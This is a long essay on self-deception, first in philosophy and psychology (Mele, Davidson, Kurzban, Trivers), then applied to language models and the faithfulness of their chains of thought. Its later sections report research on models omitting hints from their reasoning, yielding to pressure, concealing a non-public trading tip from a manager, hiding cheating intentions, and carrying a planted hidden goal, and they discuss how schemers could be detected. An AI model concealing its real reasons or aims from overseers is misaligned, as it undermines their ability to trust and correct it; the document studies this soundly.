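Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, separates two puzzles. Suppose a manager deceives herself into believing *p*, that she promoted her friend on merit. In the static paradox, she believes not-*p* as the deceiver and *p* as the deceived, but it seems impossible to believe both at once. The dynamic paradox is about how she got into that state of mind. If deceiving is intentional, she must have carried out a plan to make herself believe *p*. But she would know about the plan, and that seems to defeat it, just as her staff wouldn't believe her if they knew she was trying to mislead them.

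The static paradox is less serious than it looks. Someone can believe *p* and also believe not-*p* without believing the contradiction "*p* and not-*p*", as David Lewis did with his beliefs about the street and the railway. But Lewis's beliefs had nothing to do with each other. On the traditional view of self-deception, the manager comes to believe she was fair because she believes she wasn't and finds this painful. One belief must therefore cause the other without her comparing the two.

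The dynamic paradox disappears if the plan takes long enough. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows that this is false but expects to forget, and when he reads the entry weeks later he believes it. He has deceived himself on purpose without holding both beliefs at once. This doesn't help much with the manager, because she believed her explanation on the day she gave it.

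### Davidson's boundary and Pears's second agent

The philosopher Donald Davidson tried to explain cases without such a delay. In *Deception and Division* (1985), he describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos believes he will probably fail again. This upsets him, so he dwells on his acquaintance with the examiner and his faith in his own charm, and comes to believe he will pass.

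Davidson thinks Carlos's belief that he will fail helps to cause and sustain his belief that he will pass, but it is not a reason to think he will pass. Causes of this kind are familiar when two people are involved. In an earlier paper, Davidson imagines growing a beautiful flower because he wants a neighbour to come into his garden. The neighbour comes in to look at the flower, so Davidson's wish caused the visit but wasn't the neighbour's reason for coming. To explain how this can happen within one person, Davidson draws a boundary between the conflicting beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he did not think of the parts of the mind as autonomous territories. Both sides of Carlos's mind can share nearly everything he knows, including the examiner's name and the date of the test.

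David Pears proposed a stronger division in *Motivated Irrationality* (1984). Normally, Carlos would notice that it is irrational to expect to pass, and this would stop him from believing that he will. Pears suggests that a subsystem forms around Carlos's wish to believe he will pass, and keeps that thought from stopping him. He describes the subsystem almost as a second person, with its own aim and enough knowledge to pursue it rationally.

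Pears can therefore explain why self-deceivers seem so skilful at avoiding unwelcome thoughts, which a boundary alone doesn't explain. But he then has to explain the subsystem. Mark Johnston asked in 1988 why it would want to deceive anyone. Does it enjoy lying, or has it decided what would be best for Carlos to believe? We make little progress if we explain a person's irrationality by positing a shrewder agent inside him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* reports a consensus, even among philosophers who think self-deception is intentional, that explanations of it should avoid speculative mental divisions not needed to explain other behaviour.

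The press-secretary metaphor can suggest either kind of division. Like Pears's subsystem, the national security staff who misled Larry Speakes about Grenada knew the truth and had a reason to keep it from him. If the facts had never reached his office, nobody would have had to decide what he should know, and Davidson's boundary would be the better comparison.

### Mele's account without a deceiver

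Mele thinks philosophers created both paradoxes by assuming that self-deception works like lying to someone else. In ordinary English, a person who says "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in the car" means only that she might be mistaken. Mele therefore treats self-deception as a kind of biased belief. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, call this "deflationary" view influential and contrast it with the view that part of the self manipulates information.

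Mele proposes that a person enters self-deception in acquiring the belief that *p* if she meets four conditions:

1. Her belief that *p* is false.
2. She treats data that are, or seem, relevant to *p* in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes her belief in a nondeviant way.
4. The data she has at the time support not-*p* better than *p*.

Anyone who meets all four conditions is self-deceived, but Mele allows that people who don't meet them all may be too. The word "nondeviant" rules out freak causes. If a woman became so agitated while misreading a letter that she fell downstairs, and the blow to her head gave her the belief, she wouldn't be self-deceived.

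One of Mele's examples is Gordon, a CIA officer whom the agency suspects of being a double agent. Suppose investigators show his mother records of unexplained payments. She badly wants him to be innocent, and Mele describes four ways such a desire can affect how people treat evidence. She might decide the records are forged, although she would have trusted them if they had concerned anyone else's son. She might take Gordon's refusal to discuss the payments as proof of how well he keeps his country's secrets. She might keep thinking about how honest he was as a boy, while her mind wanders whenever she tries to think about the money. She might also look for evidence by phoning his old school friends but not his former wife. If Gordon is guilty and his mother ends up believing he is innocent, she is self-deceived, although she never believed he was guilty or planned to fool herself.

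Mele supports this with an experiment by Ziva Kunda (1987), in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article didn't threaten, showed a much smaller difference, and in the opposite direction. When the reported danger was modest, women who consumed a lot were as convinced as the others. The women may have looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully. They could have done either without intending to deceive themselves.

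### The cost of being wrong

Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, draws on a theory by the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman to explain why wanting something to be true would bias a person's search for evidence. They think people test everyday hypotheses in ways that help them avoid the errors they would mind most. The more someone wants to avoid falsely believing a claim, the more confident she has to be before she believes it and stops testing it.

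If Gordon's mother wrongly concludes that he is guilty, she may ruin her relationship with him, whereas wrongly thinking he is innocent would do her little harm. His colleagues don't want him to be guilty either, but they could be in danger if they wrongly trusted him. So although they have roughly the same evidence as his mother, they may need less of it to conclude that he is guilty.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the evidence so far makes it 40 per cent likely that Gordon is innocent. His mother will believe he is innocent once she is 60 per cent confident of it, but won't believe he is guilty until she is 95 per cent confident of that. She keeps collecting small pieces of evidence, and weighs each one fairly, until she reaches one of these points. Because she weighs the evidence fairly, her confidence in his innocence must still average 40 per cent when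 she stops. If *x* is the chance that she ends up believing in his innocence, then

0.60*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.40,

so *x* is about 0.64. She will probably decide that he is innocent although he is probably guilty. If he is guilty, she has about a 42 per cent chance of believing otherwise (0.64 × 0.40 / 0.60). A colleague with the opposite standards would stop immediately and conclude that Gordon is guilty.

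When Gordon's mother stops searching, her evidence favours his innocence, so she does not meet the condition that it should support his guilt. Mele would still be willing to call her self-deceived, because he accepts that a one-sided search can leave people with evidence that favours what they want to believe. He also thinks that fear of a serious error affects which evidence people notice and how they interpret it, which would make her mistake more likely.

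Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, raises two problems. First, Mele counts emotional distress among the costs that influence Gordon's parents, but believing he was guilty would distress them whether or not they were wrong, so the distress is not a cost of error. Second, people often accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. In an example Lynch takes from Michael Bratman, someone planning a building project assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range, though he would choose a lower figure if he had to bet on the final bill. Similarly, Gordon's colleagues might stop sharing secrets with him while thinking he is probably innocent.

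This second objection seems right about many precautions, but it doesn't show that error costs are irrelevant to belief. Gordon's mother in the numerical example really is 60 per cent confident when she stops looking, and would bet accordingly. The error costs affect what she believes by affecting how long she looks.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that people often want something to be true without deceiving themselves about it, and that an intention would explain the difference. Mele replies that we would then have to explain why the person formed the intention on one occasion and not another. His example is Don, an academic who convinces himself that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Earlier, Don had wanted just as much for the article to be ready, but he kept revising it, perhaps because he was afraid of submitting it too soon. Error costs can explain the difference between the two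 occasions without an intention, although they won't predict every case.

Other critics think Mele leaves out the tension in self-deception. The manager might insist that her friend was the stronger candidate but feel uneasy whenever someone mentions her colleague's sales figures. Mele replies that the manager may only suspect she is wrong. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of her own fairness still has reason to be nervous. In 2012 he added two optional conditions for critics who want a stricter account: the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong, and she reaches her belief by reflective reasoning that she mistakenly thinks is properly directed.

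### Kurzban's third position

Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with "self-deception"*, agrees that being wrong can be strategically useful but doubts that there is a "self" to deceive. In his book the year before, he made fun of philosophers who worry about contradictions in the mind, including the "of course" in one philosopher's argument that a person with two subsystems, S1 and S2, "cannot, of course, be both".

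His position lies between Davidson's and Mele's. Like Davidson, he accepts that one brain can hold contradictory representations, but he thinks modules routinely keep them apart, without a special boundary around painful beliefs. Like Mele, he doesn't need an inner deceiver. If one of the manager's modules represents her as fair and another represents her as having favoured her friend, he thinks no self believes both and no self deceives another.

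*A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) similarly objects that divided-mind theories describe one part of a person deceiving another instead of the self deceiving itself. But Kurzban's conclusion doesn't follow merely from the absence of a self among the modules. The manager, as a whole person, tells her staff that she chose on merit and would bet on it, and she is wrong. On Mele's account, she is self-deceived if her wish to be fair explains the mistake.

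The 2025 article offers a way to speak of "deception" without requiring an intention to deceive. It defines behaviour as deceptive when its function is to mislead, and self-deception as misleading oneself through such behaviour. On this definition, Mele's account is too broad because it counts some mistakes as deception. One of Mele's examples is Sid, who decides that Roz is playing hard to get when she refuses to go out with him. The article compares his error to telling someone that Sydney is the capital of Australia because one believes it.

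That comparison seems unfair to Mele, since Sid wouldn't have misread Roz if he hadn't wanted her to love him. But the definition suits press-secretary accounts well. If the manager's habit of putting awkward files aside exists because it helps to mislead others, and it also misleads her, she is deceiving herself even though nothing in her mind planned it. We would still need evidence that misleading people is the habit's function and not just one of its effects.

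### Evidence for two beliefs at once

Several researchers have tried to show that self-deceivers hold a true belief alongside the false one. In 1979, Gur and Sackeim set four requirements for self-deception: a person must hold two contradictory beliefs, she must hold them at the same time, she must be unaware of one of them, and a motive must explain why she is unaware of it. To find such people, they played participants recordings of voices, asked whether each voice was their own, and measured skin conductance, which rises slightly with arousal. Some people denied that a voice was theirs while their skin reacted as it typically does to one's own voice.

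Mele replies that the skin may react to weaker evidence than a person needs in order to believe something. Suppose a listener's skin reacts when the evidence that a voice is her own reaches 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but she recognises the voice only at 0.7. If a muffled recording reaches 0.5, her skin will react and she will sincerely deny that the voice is hers, without any hidden belief that it is. Douglas and Gibbins also found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the skin may respond to any familiar voice. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), a reply to Sackeim and Gur, maintains that self-deception is not needed to explain the results.

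On motive, Gur and Sackeim found that people who had just failed more often didn't recognise their own voices, while people who had just succeeded more often mistook other voices for theirs. This suggests that how people felt about themselves affected their answers. But both errors would also occur if failure made people less ready to say "that's me" and success made them more ready. In the signal-detection terms used for overclaiming, a change in bias would be enough to explain the errors, without any change in people's ability to tell the voices apart.

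Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought the study was about how rapid temperature changes affect heart rate. Between the two trials, the researchers told some students that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that tolerating it for less time was. Students tended to change their times in the direction they had been told was healthy, though this could not improve their hearts. Most denied having tried to, and they were more likely than those who admitted it to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

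Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of these students believed they hadn't tried to change their times, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that the students were trying and that most denials were sincere, but he thinks the hidden belief adds nothing to the explanation. A student who wants a healthy heart, and thinks that lasting longer would be a good sign, already has enough motivation to keep her arm in the water. She doesn't also need to believe that this is why she does it. The students knew less about their motives than Quattrone and Tversky supposed. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar with shoppers.

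Later experiments support explaining self-deception through uncertainty. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how long they tolerated pain when this seemed to indicate how good their skin would be, but their reports of how hard they had tried suggested the opposite. The paper proposes that people divide their confidence between having chosen to act and having been made to act by something outside their control, then shift it towards whichever explanation suits them. A woman might be 30 per cent confident that she tried harder and 70 per cent confident that her body was responsible, which is a single uncertain opinion rather than two contradictory beliefs. Similarly, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, used a dot-tracking task to test the idea that people can deceive themselves about what their actions show only when the situation is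 vague enough to allow it.

Neil Levy (2009) turned to anosognosia instead. Porcher, in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, describes this as an answer to Mele's challenge to find a convincing case of dual belief. Patients who deny their paralysis but avoid two-handed tasks seem to have information that they can't or won't report. This is probably the best evidence for dual belief, because a biased reading of the evidence can't easily explain why a patient avoids the tasks she says she can do. Porcher objects to the assumptions about everyday psychology used to infer contradictory beliefs from conflicting behaviour. His caution seems reasonable, since a patient might avoid a task because she suspects it will go badly, or because damaged systems for movement still influence what she attempts. Even if Levy is right about these patients, his conclusion may not extend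 to the manager, who has no brain injury.

Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett (2016) argued that healthy people also deceive themselves in a more robust way, through unconscious processes that are strategic and flexible and that retain some of the truth. The manager, for example, would seem to need some idea of which documents might prove her unfair in order to avoid them all. Research on unconscious goals appears to show that unconscious processes can be this flexible. Ran Hassin and colleagues found in 2009 that people who had first seen words about achievement adapted faster when the rule of a card-sorting game changed without warning, although they didn't report a stronger wish to do well.

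Ryan Doody's 2017 reply doubted that such research applies to self-deception, and the doubt seems justified, because winning a card game doesn't require anyone to hide the truth from herself. The research on unconscious goals is also less secure than it once seemed. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues twice failed to replicate an earlier finding that words about high performance improve people's results. The manager may avoid the documents simply because she avoids anything that makes her nervous, which requires suspicion but not knowledge.

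### When does bias become self-deception?

In their 2011 article, von Hippel and Trivers do not require dual belief for self-deception. They count many processes as self-deception, including biased searching, attention, interpretation and memory, if people favour welcome over unwelcome information in a way that reflects their goals. Because people can deceive others by leaving something out, von Hippel and Trivers think people can also deceive themselves by not finding it out. In one of their examples, an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students tested their saliva for an invented medical condition. Students for whom an unchanged test strip meant bad news waited longer for it to change colour and were more likely to test themselves again.

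On this definition, Gordon's mother deceives herself by stopping her search when she gets an answer she likes. In a commentary on the article, Steven Pinker objected that self-deception requires an accurate representation as well as an inaccurate one, and that researchers apply the theory to too many cases. If every convenient error counts as self-deception, then finding it everywhere shows only that people are biased.

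The complaint is especially strong against Trivers's evolutionary argument. Bias might exist because it misleads others, but it might also be a low-effort way to avoid serious errors, or a source of comfort. So von Hippel and Trivers can't use the saliva experiment as evidence that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others unless they show that an audience matters. But Pinker's requirement would exclude people who make sure they never learn the truth, many of whom seem to be deceiving themselves in an ordinary sense.

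### What a press secretary has to know

On a press-secretary account, the manager must be sincere and poorly informed about why she chose her friend. Mele can accept both, because if she never finished reading her colleague's file, no part of her mind has to contain the information that the colleague had the better record. Kurzban's idea of strategic ignorance requires no more than this, although he would describe the mechanisms differently.

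Trivers's idea that people hide the truth in the unconscious is more demanding, and Mele points out that Trivers's argument about leakage doesn't support it. A deceiver benefits from not consciously knowing the truth, but also believing it unconsciously doesn't help her. The unconscious belief might even produce telltale signs, as such beliefs supposedly did in the voice experiments. If people evolved to deceive others without giving themselves away, they would do better not to have the true belief at all.

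A defender of Trivers could reply that the truth is useful for other purposes. The manager may benefit from telling everyone that her friend is better, but she still needs to know whom to trust with a difficult client. We can test whether accurate information guides her behaviour by having her assign a series of projects, with a bonus each time she picks the more capable of the two and the same loss for a mistake in either direction. If she is 70 per cent confident in her friend, she should give him every project despite her doubts. If she keeps choosing the colleague, yet still bets on her friend when someone asks who is better, suspicion can't easily explain her choices, and she probably has more accurate information than she reveals in her explanations. If she chooses her friend and loses the bonuses, biased belief is enough to explain her behaviour.

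## Do the reasons that AI systems state drive what they do?

A language model is a program that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. Researchers can record every computation it performs, whereas nobody can follow a manager's thinking step by step while she compares two files. But researchers can interpret only a fraction of what they record. Developers train the model first to predict how human documents continue, then to give responses that people approve of. They don't program its methods, so they often don't know how it reaches an answer.

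Language models can give reasons before or after they answer. Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm may first write that the longest side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, while an explanation requested afterwards can't. The manager's reply to the director is an explanation given afterwards, whereas a chain of thought is more like the notes she made while reading the files.

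In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the output, though it doesn't have to list every computation. Suppose a chain of thought gives a triangle's longest side as 16 cm, but then adds 13 cm instead and reaches the right total. The model must have got 13 in a way the text leaves out, so the text isn't faithful. Barez and colleagues also want the reasoning to be sound, which seems to be a separate requirement, because a model could accurately report a bad argument.

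### How a model added 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of research on its Claude 3.5 Haiku model, gives the clearest case of a model misdescribing its own method. When the model added 36 and 59, one path of computation estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1.

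Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that their participants relied on a general theory to explain their own behavior, but the model's theory describes how people do arithmetic, which isn't how the model does it. The model's wrong explanation supports the claim that causes are hidden from the explainer. It doesn't support the claim that explanations serve the explainer's reputation, because saying it carried the 1 makes the model look no better than saying it estimated.

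The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it isn't evidence about chains of thought, which the researchers examined separately. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the chain of thought was faithful, because they could trace the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes reported a calculation that they found no trace of. Their method captures only part of the model's computation, so the calculation may still have happened. But when they added a hint that the answer to such a problem was 4, they could see the model work backwards from the hint, giving an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

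A model's stated reason can also name something that did influence its answer, even when the reason comes after the answer. In an example from Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked a model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, then explained that her symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Internal features associated with pre-eclampsia had been active before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion changed to loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

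### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Tracing even a short answer takes hours of work, so most tests compare a model's stated reasons with what changed its answer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with shoppers. Researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases in which it changes the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Šekrst's *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the rate in the same research well under 20 per cent. The figures may differ because disclosure varied with the kind of hint. Both models date from early 2025, and these rates may not hold for models released in 2026.

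Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. In their tests of three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. Replacing these chains with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the text had been contributing to those answers. They also found that a hint can influence an answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it.

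In another test, they had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the others stayed below 50 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that a single chain of thought is often merely incomplete. But a low rate of disclosure can produce the same figure. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

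1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A user who read one answer would still miss the professor's influence 87 per cent of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or was a pattern of black squares next to an option.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't mean the rest of the stated reasoning had no effect on the decision. Suppose the manager's liking for her friend leads her to write kinder notes about his file, and she then bases her decision on the notes. The notes help to cause the decision, but reading them won't reveal whether she was biased. An explanation that leaves out the deciding factor fails for that purpose, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

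How much a model's written reasoning affects its answers seems to depend on the task. Šekrst describes research in which erasing the information in some reasoning steps changed a model's answers, while other steps had little or no effect. In another study, chains of thought had more influence on problems that needed more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. This makes sense, because a model that can't complete a long calculation internally needs somewhere to write intermediate results. However, Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can produce motivated reasoning in a chain of thought.

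### Choice blindness in raters and models

Developers often improve a model by training it to produce responses like those people choose when comparing two at a time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether such raters notice when someone swaps their choice, as Johansson and Hall had done with photographs. For four of each rater's choices, the page that asked for their reasons presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Raters detected only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters detected none. One rater had preferred a response that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the rater praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, for its specific and accurate information.

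Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model chose a response and gave reasons, and the experimenter then attributed the opposite choice to it and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in between 4 and 33 per cent. The models had an advantage over the raters because their original choice and reasons were still in the text they were processing. When Wu had them initially give a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted false choices significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Wu concludes that models detect the swap by shallow text matching and not by monitoring themselves. That may be right about those four, but six models still rejected nearly every false choice.

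The models did much worse under social pressure. When the experimenter described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the median model gave in about 91 per cent of the time. Many of these models had just shown that they could identify their original choice, so this looks more like flattery than choice blindness.

### Reasons for a choice that never happened

Participants in a choice-blindness experiment make a real choice, which they can then forget. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what happens when there is no such choice. Shkolnikov gave two models released in 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A model's internal state depends entirely on the text so far, which at this point was the same in every run, so no run could contain a secret choice that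 another lacked. Yet when Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, the answers varied across all ten. A model produces probabilities for the next word, and the software uses them to pick a word partly at random, so the differences arose only as the models answered.

When the text stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned about 99.9 per cent of the probability to option 8, so they could stay consistent with a secret choice if they had one. Once the software had picked an option and added it to the text, later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. The models' explanations also matched whichever option the software had picked, even though they came after the pick and so couldn't have caused it.

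This is close to Chater's view of how people answer. But the experiment gave the models nowhere to record a choice, whereas a person who silently picks a number can remember it. The experiment also doesn't show that models never have a reason before they answer, since the model in the medical example had one.

### Evidence of introspection

Models can sometimes have information about themselves that an informed observer lacks. Felix Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical questions, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour did. Morris and colleagues' participants had a similar advantage over observers. But the models' advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks, and a model could predict what it will do without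 having access to the reasons.

Jack Lindsey (2025) tested awareness of internal causes more directly. He inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model's computations and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. According to Wu, even the best models succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. After writing a poem about elephants, Google's model Gemini reported that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. In another test, Comșa and Shanahan lowered Gemini's temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Gemini reported that its recent responses had been consistent and unsurprising, and estimated that its temperature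 was fairly low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this type of report as a minimal case of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson wouldn't have, because anyone who read the same responses could have reached the same conclusion.

### Is there a separate explainer?

A language model has no obvious equivalent of a press secretary, because the same network produces its answers and its explanations. The addition example suggests a looser separation between two learned skills, adding and describing addition. Researchers could test this by suppressing the features behind each skill in turn. If they could disrupt each skill without affecting the other, they would have a cleaner dissociation than split-brain patients provide for Gazzaniga's interpreter.

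Anthropic's researchers have also built an explainer that is literally separate from the model it explains. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, one copy of a model turns a pattern of internal activity into an English description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description. Training rewards the describing copy when the reconstruction is close. They point out that a description can identify a pattern without correctly explaining what it does, just as "the man in the red hat" can identify a thief without mentioning the theft. Even an explainer with direct access to the causes may therefore misdescribe them if its training doesn't reward describing them correctly.

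*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) divides the system differently, comparing the language model to an author and the Assistant that users talk to, such as Claude, to a character. Early training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and later training refines the Assistant. On this view, the model does the adding, and the explanation is what a helpful, human-like character would say. The theory also explains stranger errors, such as when a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

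Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On the "operating system" view, the model simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. On the intermediate "router" view, a simple mechanism selects which character to present and may serve a goal that none of the characters has. The shoggoth view resembles a government with a press secretary. The operating system view is closer to Kurzban's account of the mind, because it has no agent behind the Assistant whose aims the Assistant serves.

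The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. Outside a chat, trained models mostly continue text as they would have before their later training, which is evidence against a shoggoth with constant aims. But the Assistant's preferences sometimes affect text that isn't the Assistant's. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message announcing the result of a coin flip that would decide its next task. In 88 per cent of trials it chose the result that led to a task it preferred, and in 1 per cent it chose the other result.

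### Does training reward good-looking explanations?

Šekrst argues that a model's chain of thought resembles a press release issued after a decision, because evaluators reward reasons that seem good, safe and thorough. Rewarding only the final answers doesn't fully avoid this problem, since the same parameters produce both the answers and the reasoning. Wu's raters also show that evaluators may know little about their own preferences, which become the model's standard for a good response.

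Some false explanations make an AI system look bad, whereas they should usually be flattering if their main cause were protecting an image. Marks and colleagues started a chain of thought for Claude Opus 4 with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a goal common in stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that training gave Claude this goal. A press secretary trying to protect Claude's image would have no reason to invent it, but an author who had to continue that opening might well write the same thing.

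There is some evidence that what the listener knows affects whether models prefer to conceal information. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models played a trading system that had used a non-public tip, and a manager asked whether it had received such information. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. With negatively framed questions, the differences shrank to 8 points and 1 point. Kurzban and Aktipis would expect the speaker to be sensitive to the audience, but also to believe her own answer. Here the tip was in the text that the models were processing, so a denial looks more like impression management.

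### Does "sincere" apply?

It is unclear whether language models believe anything, so it may make no sense to call them sincere. Some of their false answers are also neither lies nor honest mistakes. Shkolnikov found that random selection sometimes produced a false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher probability.

It makes more sense to call the Assistant sincere, in the way that a fictional character can be. A detective in a novel may sincerely say that he found the murderer by logic, but his sincerity isn't evidence of how the author works, since the author chose the murderer before writing the first chapter. Likewise, Claude can be sincere within the conversation when it says that it carried the 1, even if its account is useless as evidence of how the model adds.

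### A sincere explainer or a schemer?

The evidence about explanations suggests that a model could misstate the causes of its behaviour without meaning to deceive anyone. Evaluators reward explanations that look good and can't see the computations behind them, so an accurate explanation gets no more reward than a plausible inaccurate one unless someone can spot the errors. A model can get that reward by learning what good explanations look like, which it has largely learned from human writing already. Some researchers worry that training could instead produce a schemer, a model that has aims of its own and knowingly hides them to avoid correction. A schemer would also have to represent the real cause of its behaviour, predict that evaluators would dislike it, and leave it out of the explanation while continuing to act on it. If training tends to find the simplest solution, we might expect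 it to produce a model that never had the real cause available to report, and so isn't concealing it.

Marks and colleagues similarly appeal to simplicity when they suggest that training reuses characters a model can already simulate instead of creating new aims. Trivers's argument about leakage supports the same conclusion, because a model that doesn't represent the truth leaves no trace of it for researchers to find.

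But the argument doesn't show that ignorance is simpler than concealment. People in human writing often hide their motives, so a model may have learned to do that too. Šekrst describes research in which too much pressure on a chain of thought taught models to hide their intention to cheat. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but Anthropic found internal features that represented it. Because the researchers had put the goal there, this shows that a model can have information its explanations leave out, but not that ordinary training causes this. The same model might also know about an illegal trade without knowing how it adds.

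Researchers could try to distinguish an uninformed explainer from a schemer by combining a hint test with Shkolnikov's manipulation of what the listener knows. They would plant a hint that changes the model's answer, then tell the model either that the user has seen the hint or that the user hasn't. An uninformed explainer should leave the hint out of its explanation equally often in both cases, while a schemer should leave it out mainly when the user doesn't know. Researchers could also check whether features representing the hint are active while the model writes its explanation, and whether suppressing them changes the explanation.

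Finding that the explainer is uninformed would be only partly reassuring. A reader may see nothing wrong with the reasons it gives for harmful behaviour, whereas a schemer's reasoning may contain a slip that gives it away.
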